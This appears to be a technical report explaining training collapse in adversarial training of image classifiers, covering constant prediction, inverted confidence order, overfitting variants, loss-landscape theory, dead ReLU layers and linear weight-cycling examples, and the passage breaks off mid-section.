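# Training collapse in adversarial training: why it happens and how regularisers prevent it

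## Adversarial training and the ways it can fail

Adversarial training is a way of making a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images, more resistant to adversarial examples. These are inputs that look unchanged to a person but that the network gets wrong. During training, an algorithm alters each image slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network's weights to classify the altered image correctly. In their survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) called adversarial training the most effective defence in practice.

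Sometimes the training itself breaks down. The network may settle on the same output for every image, or it may give the correct class a higher probability when an image is heavily altered than when it is mildly altered. Both failures arise from the way adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and updating it.

### The attack and the weight update

Small changes to an image can have large effects because there are so many pixels to change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a single unit that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 values,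 so with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 (eight of the 255 steps of brightness) the sum moves by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size barely shifts the sum, because its contributions mostly cancel.

The limit ε is the attack's budget. It usually applies to each pixel value separately, as a bound on the max norm of the perturbation δ, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Some papers instead bound the Euclidean length of δ (the L2 norm), so budgets under the two norms are not directly comparable. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, changes each by only about 2.3/255.

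Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss, which is large when the network's prediction is poor. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted perturbation that makes the loss on this image as large as possible. The outer minimisation is the training, which changes the weights to make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, small. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no perturbation within the budget could make the network misclassify any of them.

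For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

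For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, this single step is the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%. A deep network is only roughly linear around any given image, and the linear approximation gets worse as ε grows.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps instead of one large one. It recomputes the gradient each time and, whenever a step leaves the budget, pulls the image back inside:

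$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls the perturbation back within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels with a budget of 8. Seven such steps could change a pixel by 14 levels, so Π is needed to keep the change within the budget. They also checked whether PGD solves the inner problem well enough to rely on. For each of several images, they started it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conceded that a rare, much worse perturbation could still exist that gradients do not find.

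After the attack, the training program performs the outer update. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed image, treating the perturbation as fixed, and takes a gradient descent step. It then attacks the next batch of images using the new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this update by showing that the gradient at the exact worst-case perturbation gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed another limitation, which is that with a sign-based attack the update cannot account for how the attack will change once the weights have moved.

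Plain adversarial training, also called vanilla AT or PGD-AT, does this with PGD and adds no other terms to the loss. It is slow because each PGD step needs its own gradient. Bai and colleagues cite a figure of 3 to 30 times the duration of standard training, which explains why researchers remain interested in training with FGSM alone.

### Accuracy and true-class confidence

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after an attack has perturbed each image within the budget. It means little unless the reader knows which attack was used. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Each of the three robust accuracies is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack within the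 budget.

Robust accuracy has improved since, but it still lags well behind clean accuracy. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tested pretrained robust networks with stronger variants of PGD at a perturbation budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 model scored 92.44% on clean images and about 67% under the strongest attacks. A model of the same architecture scored 95.56% and about 64% on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Collapsed runs fall far short of the robust accuracy that successful training can reach.

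Accuracy records only whether the correct class came first. The finer measure is true-class confidence, the probability $p_y$ that the network gives to the correct class. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is a direct function of it:

$$L = -\ln p_y$$

Cross-entropy loss rises as confidence in the true class falls. The loss is about 0.11 at a confidence of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.303 at 0.1. An attack that raises the loss therefore lowers that confidence. One would expect a larger perturbation along the attack's path to lower it further, but in an inverted order the larger perturbation gives higher confidence than the smaller one.

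### Recognising constant prediction in a training log

Suppose a network gives the same probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_{10}$ for every image. If class k makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, the average loss is $-\sum_k \pi_k \ln q_k$, which is smallest when each $q_k$ equals $\pi_k$. So a network that ignores the image can lower its loss a little by matching its output to the class frequencies, but it can't lower it any further.

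With ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, the constant output with the lowest cross-entropy loss is uniform, giving a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303 and an accuracy of 10%. Accuracy alone is not enough to identify this case, because a network that always put 99% of its probability on one class and split the rest evenly would also score 10%, but its loss would be about 6.1.

SVHN needs more care because its digits are not equally common. In *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020), the label shares in the test set range from 0.06 for the rarest digit to 0.20 for the most common, presumably 1. A model that always answered with the most common digit would have a test accuracy of about 20%. One SVHN run in *IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) kept returning to 19.587%. The test set has 26,032 digits, according to the dataset card on Hugging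 Face, and 5,099 is the only number of correct answers that gives 19.587%. That count rounds to a share of 0.20, as does any count from 5,077 to 5,336, so the match is good evidence but not proof that the model was always answering with the most common digit.

On SVHN, a uniform output gives a loss of 2.303 whatever the labels, and an output that matches the digit frequencies of the training set gives a little under 2.24. A run that stays near the lower value has learned how common each digit is but nothing about what the digits look like.

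Another sign is that clean and robust accuracy are equal. If the output does not depend on the image, no change to the image can affect it. Xu and colleagues report an example on CIFAR-10 from a network trained without adversarial training. They added a penalty on how much the network's internal features reveal about the input, and the resulting ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) scored 10.00% both on clean images and under each of three attacks.

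A single measurement can't establish collapse, because a freshly initialised network also tends to start near a loss of 2.303 and an accuracy of 10%. The numbers have to stay there for many epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). *SOAR* (2020) describes such a case on SVHN, where a ten-layer ResNet trained on ten-step PGD examples did no better than a randomly initialised network on clean or attacked images. Even when accuracy is near the level expected from collapse, the diagnosis remains an inference until someone counts the predicted classes. Mądry and colleagues reported that small networks they trained against PGD ended up "always predicting a fixed class", although the same networks could learn to classify accurately from clean images.

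Some failed runs stop just short of this state. *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* (2021) mentions SVHN training that settled at a recognition rate of about 23%. If that is ordinary test accuracy, it is too high for a network that gives every image the same label, so the network must have distinguished at least some digits.

### Four failures that are easy to confuse

The literature on adversarial training tends to conflate four failures, two of which are constant prediction and an inverted order. The other two are forms of overfitting, in which a network does well on what it was trained on and badly on something else.

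| Failure | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at constant prediction | The network gives the same output for every input | Loss stays near 2.303 (ten classes) and accuracy near the share of one class, with or without an attack |
| Inverted order | True-class confidence is higher on a heavily perturbed input than on a mildly perturbed copy of it | Compare confidence at several perturbation sizes; accuracy alone can miss it |
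| Catastrophic overfitting | During single-step training, robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly disappears | Accuracy under PGD drops sharply while accuracy under FGSM stays high |
| Robust overfitting | Robust accuracy on test images falls late in training | Robust accuracy falls on test images while it holds or rises on training images |

A network that gives exactly the same prediction for every input has the same confidence at every perturbation size, so it cannot show an inverted order. It is not overfitting either, because it has not fitted the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues made the related observation that adversarial training makes underfitting worse in simple models that already underfit.

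Catastrophic overfitting makes a network fail on attacks other than the one used in training, while robust overfitting makes it fail on new images under the same attack. Mądry and colleagues saw an outcome similar to catastrophic overfitting, which they called label leaking, when they trained with FGSM at large budgets. The networks fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. *ZeroGrad* (2021), which proposes a way to prevent catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training, also reports a pattern on SVHN that resembles robust overfitting, in which test accuracy was relatively high early on and then fell over the remaining epochs. The paper does not establish the cause, and its remedy was to keep the weights from whichever of the 15 epochs had the best robust accuracy on held-out images.

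"Neural collapse" is an orderly geometry that appears late in training, when the features of each class gather around their mean and the class means spread out at equal angles. It is a different phenomenon from training collapse. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports it in adversarially trained networks as well as ordinary ones.

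Authors use different terms for these failures. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) uses "training collapse" for SVHN runs that broke down at L2 budgets of 0.5 and above. *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* says that training on SVHN with a constant perturbation step "will fail". Xu and colleagues write that their SVHN network "does not always converge", whereas Mądry and colleagues write that their small networks do converge, but to a fixed class. So "non-convergence" in one paper and "convergence" in another may well refer to the same event.

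In the rest of this report, "training collapse" means training that ends in or stays near constant prediction, or that produces an inverted order. We refer to catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting separately by name. "Failure to converge" is too vague to identify which failure occurred without also reporting the loss, the accuracy and the attack.

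## Why large perturbations trap training near a constant prediction

A network that gives the same output for every image has the same loss however strong the attack is. For any other network, the worst-case loss never falls as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation a smaller one allows. With a large enough budget, constant prediction may give the lowest worst-case loss, and training may have difficulty moving away from it even at much smaller budgets. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for linear models in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* and then measured what happens in deep networks.

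### An example with one weight

A simple example has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The loss is small when θx is very negative, so ordinary training keeps decreasing θ. At θ = 0, the model's output doesn't depend on its input, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

Suppose an attack can move x by up to ε. When θ is negative, the attack does the most damage by lowering x to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.6, the input falls to 0.4, which is still positive, so a negative θ still helps. With ε = 1.2, the input falls to −0.2, and because its sign has flipped, a negative θ does worse than θ = 0.

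| θ | Loss without attack | Worst-case loss, ε = 0.6 | Worst-case loss, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.049 | 0.263 | 1.037 |
| −1 | 0.313 | 0.513 | 0.798 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1.313 | 1.784 | 2.305 |

Under the smaller budget, learning lowers the loss, since moving from 0 to −1 cuts it from 0.693 to 0.513. Under the larger budget, any move away from zero raises the loss. This switch happens at ε = 1, where the attack can erase the input completely.

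The benefit of moving θ away from zero shrinks well before it disappears. As θ decreases from 0, the worst-case loss initially falls at a rate of ½(1 − ε), which is 0.5 without an attack, 0.2 at ε = 0.6, and 0 at ε = 1.

### When zero weights are the best a linear model can do

Liu and colleagues generalised this to linear classifiers with three or more classes. Such a model multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W to get one score per class. If W = 0, the loss is ln K for K classes, whatever the input or the budget. Write $g_\varepsilon(x, W)$ for the worst-case loss on an input x, and consider the weights that no rescaling can make better than zero:

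$$\mathcal{T}_\varepsilon = \{\,W : 0 \in \arg\min_{\gamma}\, g_\varepsilon(x, \gamma W)\,\}$$

Their Theorem 1 shows that this set grows with ε and, above some budget ε̄, contains every W. Raising ε never lowers the loss at γW, and the loss at zero stays at ln K, so weights that could not achieve a lower loss than zero weights still cannot. Once the set contains every W, zero weights minimise the adversarial loss, and a training run that optimises perfectly returns a constant classifier.

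Their proof has a gap, because its formula for ε̄ grows without limit as W shrinks and so does not give one budget that works for all weights. A shorter argument gives such a budget. If ε is at least as large as the brightest pixel, the attack can turn the image black. For any W, a linear model without a bias term then gives every class a score of zero, so its loss is ln K and its worst-case loss cannot be lower.

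Over a whole dataset the threshold can be much lower. With two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a single weight vector w, the worst-case loss on an image has an exact form:

$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y\,w^{\top}x \,+\, \varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Averaging the slope of this expression at w = 0 over the data shows that zero weights are optimal exactly when ε is at least half the largest difference in any pixel between the two classes' average images. If those averages differ by at most 0.1 in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, a linear classifier learns nothing at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), even if it could separate the unperturbed images well.

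Linear regression behaves similarly. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, 2023) showed that adversarial training can be equivalent to ridge regression and the Lasso, two standard methods that shrink coefficients towards zero. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a default budget that sets all coefficients to zero when the outputs are random, but still lets the model predict nearly as well as possible when there is a pattern to find. Shrinking to zero is therefore the right response to noise, and becomes a failure only when the budget is large enough to hide a real pattern as well.

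Below the threshold, training escapes zero but may do so very slowly. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied two-class data that some linear classifier can classify correctly under every permitted perturbation. They proved that gradient descent from zero weights eventually finds a robust direction, for any constant step size. But for any large number of steps T, they also constructed such a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the step size.

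That dataset has a single example, with one large feature and many tiny ones, each smaller than the budget. Whenever the weight on a tiny feature moves off zero, the attack reverses the sign of that feature, and a later update pushes the weight back across zero. With large steps, these oscillating weights add more to the loss than the large feature removes. The construction is extreme, since it needs 16T⁴ tiny features, but it shows that the existence of a robust solution does not guarantee that training will escape within a set time.

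### Deep networks start slowly under large budgets

Theorem 1 assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is false for a deep network. A cruder limit holds for every classifier. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and ε is at least 0.5, the attack can turn every image into the same mid-grey, so with K equally common classes, no classifier can achieve a loss below ln K. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about 0.03, is far below 0.5. Robust networks exist at this budget, but training may not reach them.

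Common initialisation schemes set the weights close to zero, so training starts where the output barely depends on the image and an attack has little effect. Liu and colleagues averaged the loss of their CIFAR-10 model over ten random settings of the weights. It was 2.3034 on clean images and 2.3071 under attack at 8/255, both almost exactly ln 10, the loss of a uniform guess.

They then trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD with several perturbation budgets. Over the first 2,000 weight updates, they recorded the gradient size, the error on attacked training images, and the distance of the weights from their starting point. Under large budgets the gradients were small, the weights stayed near their starting point, and the error improved little. The weights moved away faster and the error fell sooner under small budgets, where the gradients were larger.

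The linear case suggests that a feature is useful only to the extent that it survives the attack, so a larger perturbation budget weakens the gradient signal for learning it. Applying this explanation to deep networks is an analogy that the measurements support, but it has not been proved.

With the budget fixed at 8/255 throughout, the ResNet18 started slowly but did not collapse. It reached a clean error of 18.6% after 200 epochs, so for this network the region near the start only delayed training. At larger budgets, training may never leave this region. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that, from a random start, the adversarial loss does not fall far enough even on the training images. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses ε/2 for the first epochs because the early gradients are small.

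### The worst-case input can jump

Late in training the problem reverses, and the gradient in adversarial training stays large. Over the last 2,000 updates it was larger for larger perturbation budgets, whereas in ordinary training it was almost zero, as expected near a minimum. Liu and colleagues describe the adversarially trained network as still bouncing around at the end.

The example with one weight shows how this can happen. The worst-case input is 1 − ε when θ is slightly below zero and 1 + ε when it is slightly above. A tiny change in θ across zero therefore moves the input used to compute the gradient by 2ε, and the slope of the loss jumps from ½(1 − ε) to ½(1 + ε). The jump equals ε, so it doubles when the perturbation budget doubles.

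Proposition 2 puts a limit on such jumps for models in general. Take two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and let x₁ and x₂ be the worst-case inputs for each. The gradients can differ because the weights differ, and because the inputs differ. If the ordinary loss is smooth, the first difference is at most $L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$ and the second at most $L_{\theta x}\|x_1-x_2\|$, where the two L's are constants of the model. Both inputs lie within ε of the same image, so they are at most 2ε apart:

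$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

As θ₂ approaches θ₁, the first term vanishes but the second does not, so two almost identical networks may have quite different gradients. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. For ReLU networks, whose ordinary loss already has kinks, the bound includes two more constants, but the term in ε remains.

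They also found these jumps in trained CIFAR-10 networks, but only along some directions. They moved the weights a short distance in opposite directions, attacked both of the resulting networks, and compared the perturbations. The two perturbations were nearly the same when the weights moved along a random direction, but much less alike along the direction in which the loss curves most, where the robust error also rose sharply.

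A second result, Theorem 2, concerns the size of the late gradients. If the step size is set to shrink with the planned number of updates, then after enough updates

$$P\big(\|\nabla L_\varepsilon\| > \gamma\,\varepsilon L_{\theta x}\big) < \frac{4}{\gamma^2 - 2\gamma + 4}, \qquad \gamma \ge 2.$$

At γ = 2 the right-hand side is 1, which is no restriction. At γ = 4 it is a third, and at γ = 10 about 5%. This upper limit allows large gradients, in proportion to the budget, but doesn't prove that they occur. The evidence for that comes from the measurements. A later theoretical paper, *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), relies on a compatible result, that adversarial training only gets to within some distance of a local minimum. Smaller steps or larger batches reduce the part of that distance that comes from gradient noise, but not the rest, which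 grows as ε².

The small early gradients and the large late ones cause separate problems. Early on, the network has learned little, and the gradients are too small to get it started. Later it has learned something useful, but abrupt changes in the gradient stop it from settling. Larger steps might help with the first problem but would worsen the second, and Liu and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate did not make the optimisation easier. Only the first problem bears directly on constant prediction, since a network that has not settled by the end of training can still have respectable accuracy.

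### How far the argument about jumps holds

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* that Proposition 2 does not prove that the gradient jumps. The proposition treats x₁ and x₂ as free to lie anywhere within the budget, but each depends on the weights. If the worst-case input moves smoothly as the weights change, the adversarial loss is smooth too.

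This analysis covers linear classifiers with two classes. Under an L2 budget, the worst-case perturbation is parallel to the weight vector and has length ε, so it turns smoothly as the weights change, except near zero weights, where a tiny change can reverse the vector's direction. Under a per-pixel budget, each pixel moves by +ε or −ε according to the sign of its weight, so its perturbation jumps by 2ε whenever that sign changes. Jumps are therefore more common under the per-pixel budget, but both budgets produce them at zero weights, where the classifier is constant.

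*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) replaces the general 2ε with the actual distance between the two worst-case perturbations. That distance can be much larger for sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. In its experiments with single-step training against these attacks, accuracy on clean images swung widely throughout, as one would expect if small changes in the weights cause abrupt changes in the loss.

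Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for the weight update, also requires a unique worst-case input. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 result that, when several inputs share the highest loss, following the gradient at one of them can raise the robust loss. When the weights are zero, all permitted inputs give the same loss, so the worst-case input is not unique.

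It is less clear whether adversarial training generally leads to sharper minima, where the loss curves more steeply around the final weights. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained with larger budgets ended in sharper minima. Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness during training on CIFAR-10 with four types of network. It rose at first and then drifted downwards, whereas in ordinary training it mostly hovered around a level set by the step size. When they replaced the attack with small random perturbations, the ordinary pattern returned, so the attack itself seems to cause the decline. The two studies are hard to compare because Feng and Paudice used squared error and computed each update from the full training set, while Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy and small batches, and compared finished networks across budgets.

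### How a dead layer fixes the output

Networks built from ReLU units can also reach a constant prediction through dead units, and this can be irreversible. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is dead if this sum plus the bias is negative for every training input. Its output and slope are then always zero, so no gradient reaches its weights to make it active again.

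Adversarial training favours dead units because no perturbation can act through them. An active unit passes on useful information about the image, but the attack can also manipulate its output. If this manipulation raises the loss more than the information lowers it, silencing the unit reduces the adversarial loss. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found more inactive units in adversarially trained networks.

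A few dead units do little harm, but a whole dead layer ends learning:

1. Every unit in the layer outputs zero for every image, so later layers receive the same input each time and the network's output is constant.
2. The gradient has to pass back through the dead layer to reach the layers before it. It gets multiplied by zero, so those layers stop learning.
3. Later layers can still adjust their biases. With cross-entropy, all this can do is bring the constant output closer to the class frequencies.

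Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, proved the corresponding result for ordinary training on regression problems. Once a layer outputs zero for every input, gradient-based training leads to a constant function. The constant is the mean of the targets under squared error and the median under absolute error.

They also showed why width matters. If initialisation makes each weight equally likely to be positive or negative and sets the biases to zero, a given active input silences all N units of a layer with probability (1/2)^N. For a network with L layers, of which the last has no ReLU, the chance that at least one layer is silent for that input is

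$$1 - \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\big(1 - 2^{-N_l}\big)$$

For ten layers, this is about 92% at width 2, 44% at width 4 and about 0.014% at width 16. In their experiments, around 90% of ten-layer networks of width 2 collapsed to a constant when trained to compute |x|, which a two-layer network of the same width can represent exactly.

Networks for image classification are usually much wider than this, so they rarely start with a dead layer. If one appears during adversarial training, the updates have presumably caused it. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (Douglas and Yu, 2018) reports units dying during ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and its analysis indicates that this can happen however the weights are initialised. In a narrow layer, fewer units have to die before the whole layer blocks the signal.

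Liu and colleagues saw the effect of width when they trained LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, on MNIST's handwritten digits at ε = 0.4. The two narrowest networks failed to converge when ε was constant throughout training. The narrowest had only 4 and 8 channels in its two convolutional layers. Both networks trained successfully when ε rose gradually to 0.4.

Mądry and colleagues attributed their small networks' collapse to one fixed class to limited capacity, arguing that a small network has to sacrifice accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness. Capacity cannot fully explain why the LeNets failed, because a reasonably robust setting of the same weights existed and training at a constant budget did not find it. It may still explain the failures in the earlier study. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) reports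 another ambiguous case, a small CIFAR-10 network that reached 68.8% on clean images with ordinary training. The paper lists the result of standard adversarial training as "collapse" after attempts at three learning rates. The paper's modified form of adversarial training reached between 57.9% and 67.4%, which shows that the network could learn from some kinds of adversarial example.

Dead layers are a less likely explanation for collapse in a ResNet18. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, found that batch normalisation and skip connections reduce the problem. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values across a batch, so a unit is less likely to stay negative on every image. A skip connection carries the signal around a group of layers, so the output can still depend on the image if one of them dies. The slow start that Liu and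 colleagues measured in ResNet18 can therefore be explained without dead layers.

### Why an inverted order needs another explanation

The theory above concerns constant prediction and cannot explain an inverted order. It assumes that the attack finds the exact worst case for the current weights. Under that assumption, a larger budget can never increase true-class confidence, because the attack could always use the smaller perturbation instead. An inverted order along the attack's path can therefore arise only if the attack misses the worst case or the weights have changed since the attack computed the perturbation.

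## How a weight update can favour the more heavily perturbed input

An attack computes its perturbation for one setting of the weights. After a training update changes those weights, the perturbation may become less effective or stop working. When the weights are small, a single update can reverse their signs. The old perturbation then pushes the image towards the correct class, and a larger perturbation pushes it further.

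A linear classifier is enough to show the effect. The calculation below is an unpublished illustration, but two published analyses of linear models cover almost the same dynamics.

### A weight that keeps crossing zero

The two-class linear classifier used earlier has a weight $w_i$ on each feature $x_i$ and labels y = ±1. If m is its output times y, its confidence in the true class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$ and the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The most damaging perturbation within the budget moves feature i by $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$, whatever the feature values.

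The training program holds this perturbation fixed and takes a gradient step with learning rate η. When the weights are near zero, m is near zero too, and the loss falls at a rate of about ½ as m rises. On average, each weight therefore changes as follows:

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i + \frac{\eta}{2}\big(\mu_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\big)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average of $y\,x_i$. If the classes are equally common, $\mu_i$ is half the difference between their averages for that feature. Suppose $\mu_i$ is positive, so the weight should be too. While the weight is positive, the attack subtracts ε from the feature's average contribution. If ε is larger than $\mu_i$, the perturbed feature points to the wrong class on average, and the update lowers the weight. Once the weight is negative, the attack adds ε instead, and the update raises the weight by much more than it lowered it before.

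With η = 0.1, μ = 0.02 and ε = 8/255 (about 0.0314), a positive weight loses 0.00057 per update and a negative one gains 0.00257. A weight that starts at 0.0003 moves like this:

| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.00030 | −0.00027 | 0.00230 | 0.00173 | 0.00116 | 0.00059 | 0.00003 | −0.00054 | 0.00203 |

The weight drops below zero, jumps back up at the next update, then drifts down and crosses zero again. Over a long run the rises and falls must balance, so the weight is negative for a share (ε − μ)/2ε of the updates, or 18% here. The best value for this weight is zero, because the budget ε exceeds μ, but fixed-size steps keep overshooting it. Halving the learning rate halves the width of the swing but does not stop it.

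If μ exceeds ε, there is no cycle. With μ = 0.05, a positive weight keeps growing, by about 0.0009 per update while the weights are small. A weight that starts negative changes sign once and then stays positive.

### What a stale perturbation does to confidence

Suppose an update has just changed the weights from $w$ to $w'$. Take the perturbation computed against the old weights and shrink it to a fraction t of its full length. Its effect depends on which weights have changed sign:

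$$m(t) = m(0) + t\,\varepsilon\Big(\sum_{\text{sign changed}} |w'_i| \;-\; \sum_{\text{sign kept}} |w'_i|\Big)$$

A fresh attack, computed against $w'$, gives $m(0) - t\,\varepsilon\sum_i |w'_i|$, which always falls as t grows. The stale perturbation raises m if the weights that changed sign have a larger total magnitude than those that didn't. Near m = 0, confidence changes by about a quarter of the change in m, so the rise in confidence is nearly proportional to the length of the perturbation.

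For a sense of scale, imagine 3,072 features that all have μ = 0.02 and weights that all follow the path above. At the second update every weight goes from −0.00027 to 0.0023. For an image in which every $y\,x_i$ equals 0.02, confidence in the true class is then:

| Perturbation | No perturbation | Half length | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale, computed before the update | 53.5% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
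| Fresh, computed after the update | 53.5% | 50.8% | 48.0% |

The weights and the image are the same in both rows. The order would appear inverted in a training log that recorded confidence on each batch's perturbed images after the update, but not under a new attack on the same network. Plain adversarial training computes a new attack for every batch, so it does not train on stale perturbations. Each update trains on the perturbation computed just before it, which is why confidence can rise most on that perturbed image.

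The example exaggerates the effect because all its weights flip together. If the weights are instead spread evenly over the cycle, some flip while others drift down without changing sign. Adding up their sizes shows that the stale perturbation then helps on balance only if ε is more than √3 (about 1.73) times μ. At ε = 8/255, a feature with μ = 0.02 falls just short of this threshold, and one with μ below 0.018 meets it.

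The first update flips a weight's sign only if the weight is extremely small. If every weight starts within 0.00057 of zero, the update flips them all. A common starting range for a layer with 3,072 inputs is ±1/√3072, or ±0.018. This is about thirty times wider, so most weights would first have to drift to zero, and they would get there at different times.

The effect should also fade as training goes on. A feature with μ = 0.1 is strong enough to survive the attack, and its weight grows by about 0.0034 per update. The weights of weak features with μ = 0.02 never exceed 0.0026, so one strong feature outweighs 100 weak ones combined after about 75 updates, even if the weak weights all flip together. From then on, a stale perturbation lowers confidence, but by less than a fresh one does. If this mechanism produces an inverted order at all, it should do so early in training, or when nearly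 every feature is weaker than the budget.

### The same cycle on Gaussian data

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) contains the closest published match. Its two classes are equally likely, and each feature is normally distributed with mean yμ, where μ is positive. The loss is linear, −y times the classifier's output, so its slope is constant. The update rule is therefore the one above without the factor ½, and it holds for weights of any size, whereas the logistic version holds only for weights near zero.

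Hayes proved that a weight grows without limit if ε is smaller than μ and keeps changing sign if ε is larger. He also proved that, once this cycle starts, the weight is never negative for more than one update in a row. In his worked example, with ε = 1.5μ, the weight is positive at five out of six updates.

This helps accuracy on unperturbed data, because here any classifier with positive weights is as accurate as possible. Hayes ran 100,000 updates on a single feature with μ = 1 and unit variance, for budgets of up to 20. In every case, the weight was positive more often than negative, under both the linear loss and cross-entropy. With the linear loss and ε = 20, the final classifier scored 84.06%, close to the best possible score of 84.13%. But the balance argument above implies that the weight is negative at 47.5% of updates for this budget, so the classifier might well have scored about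 16% if the run had stopped one update earlier or later.

His runs with 100 features show the risk. With budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4 times μ, test accuracy was perfect after about ten epochs. At ten times μ, accuracy averaged between 80 and 90% under the linear loss and cross-entropy. Under the hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly by a wide enough margin, accuracy swung from 0% at around epoch 80 to 100% at around epoch 175. The average weights were also at their lowest and highest at those two points.

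Hayes presented the result as a warning against generalising from linear models. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, and test accuracy never rose above 10% at budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, so any cycling that took place did not help the network. This failure is unsurprising, because budgets this large can turn every image almost or entirely grey. It still shows that a linear model's ability to learn under an enormous budget does not carry over to this network. His experiments do not settle whether the sign changes carry over at ordinary budgets.

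### When both sides respond fully

Hayes's classifier takes a small step after each attack. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier that instead trains to completion each time. They treated adversarial training as a game in which the attacker picks the worst perturbation for the current weights, the classifier finds the best weights for the perturbed data, and the two keep alternating.

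Their classifier is again linear, with the hinge loss and a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector. The features can follow any distribution, as long as their means in the two classes are μ and −μ and they are independent given the label. A feature is "non-robust" if its μ is at most ε in absolute value.

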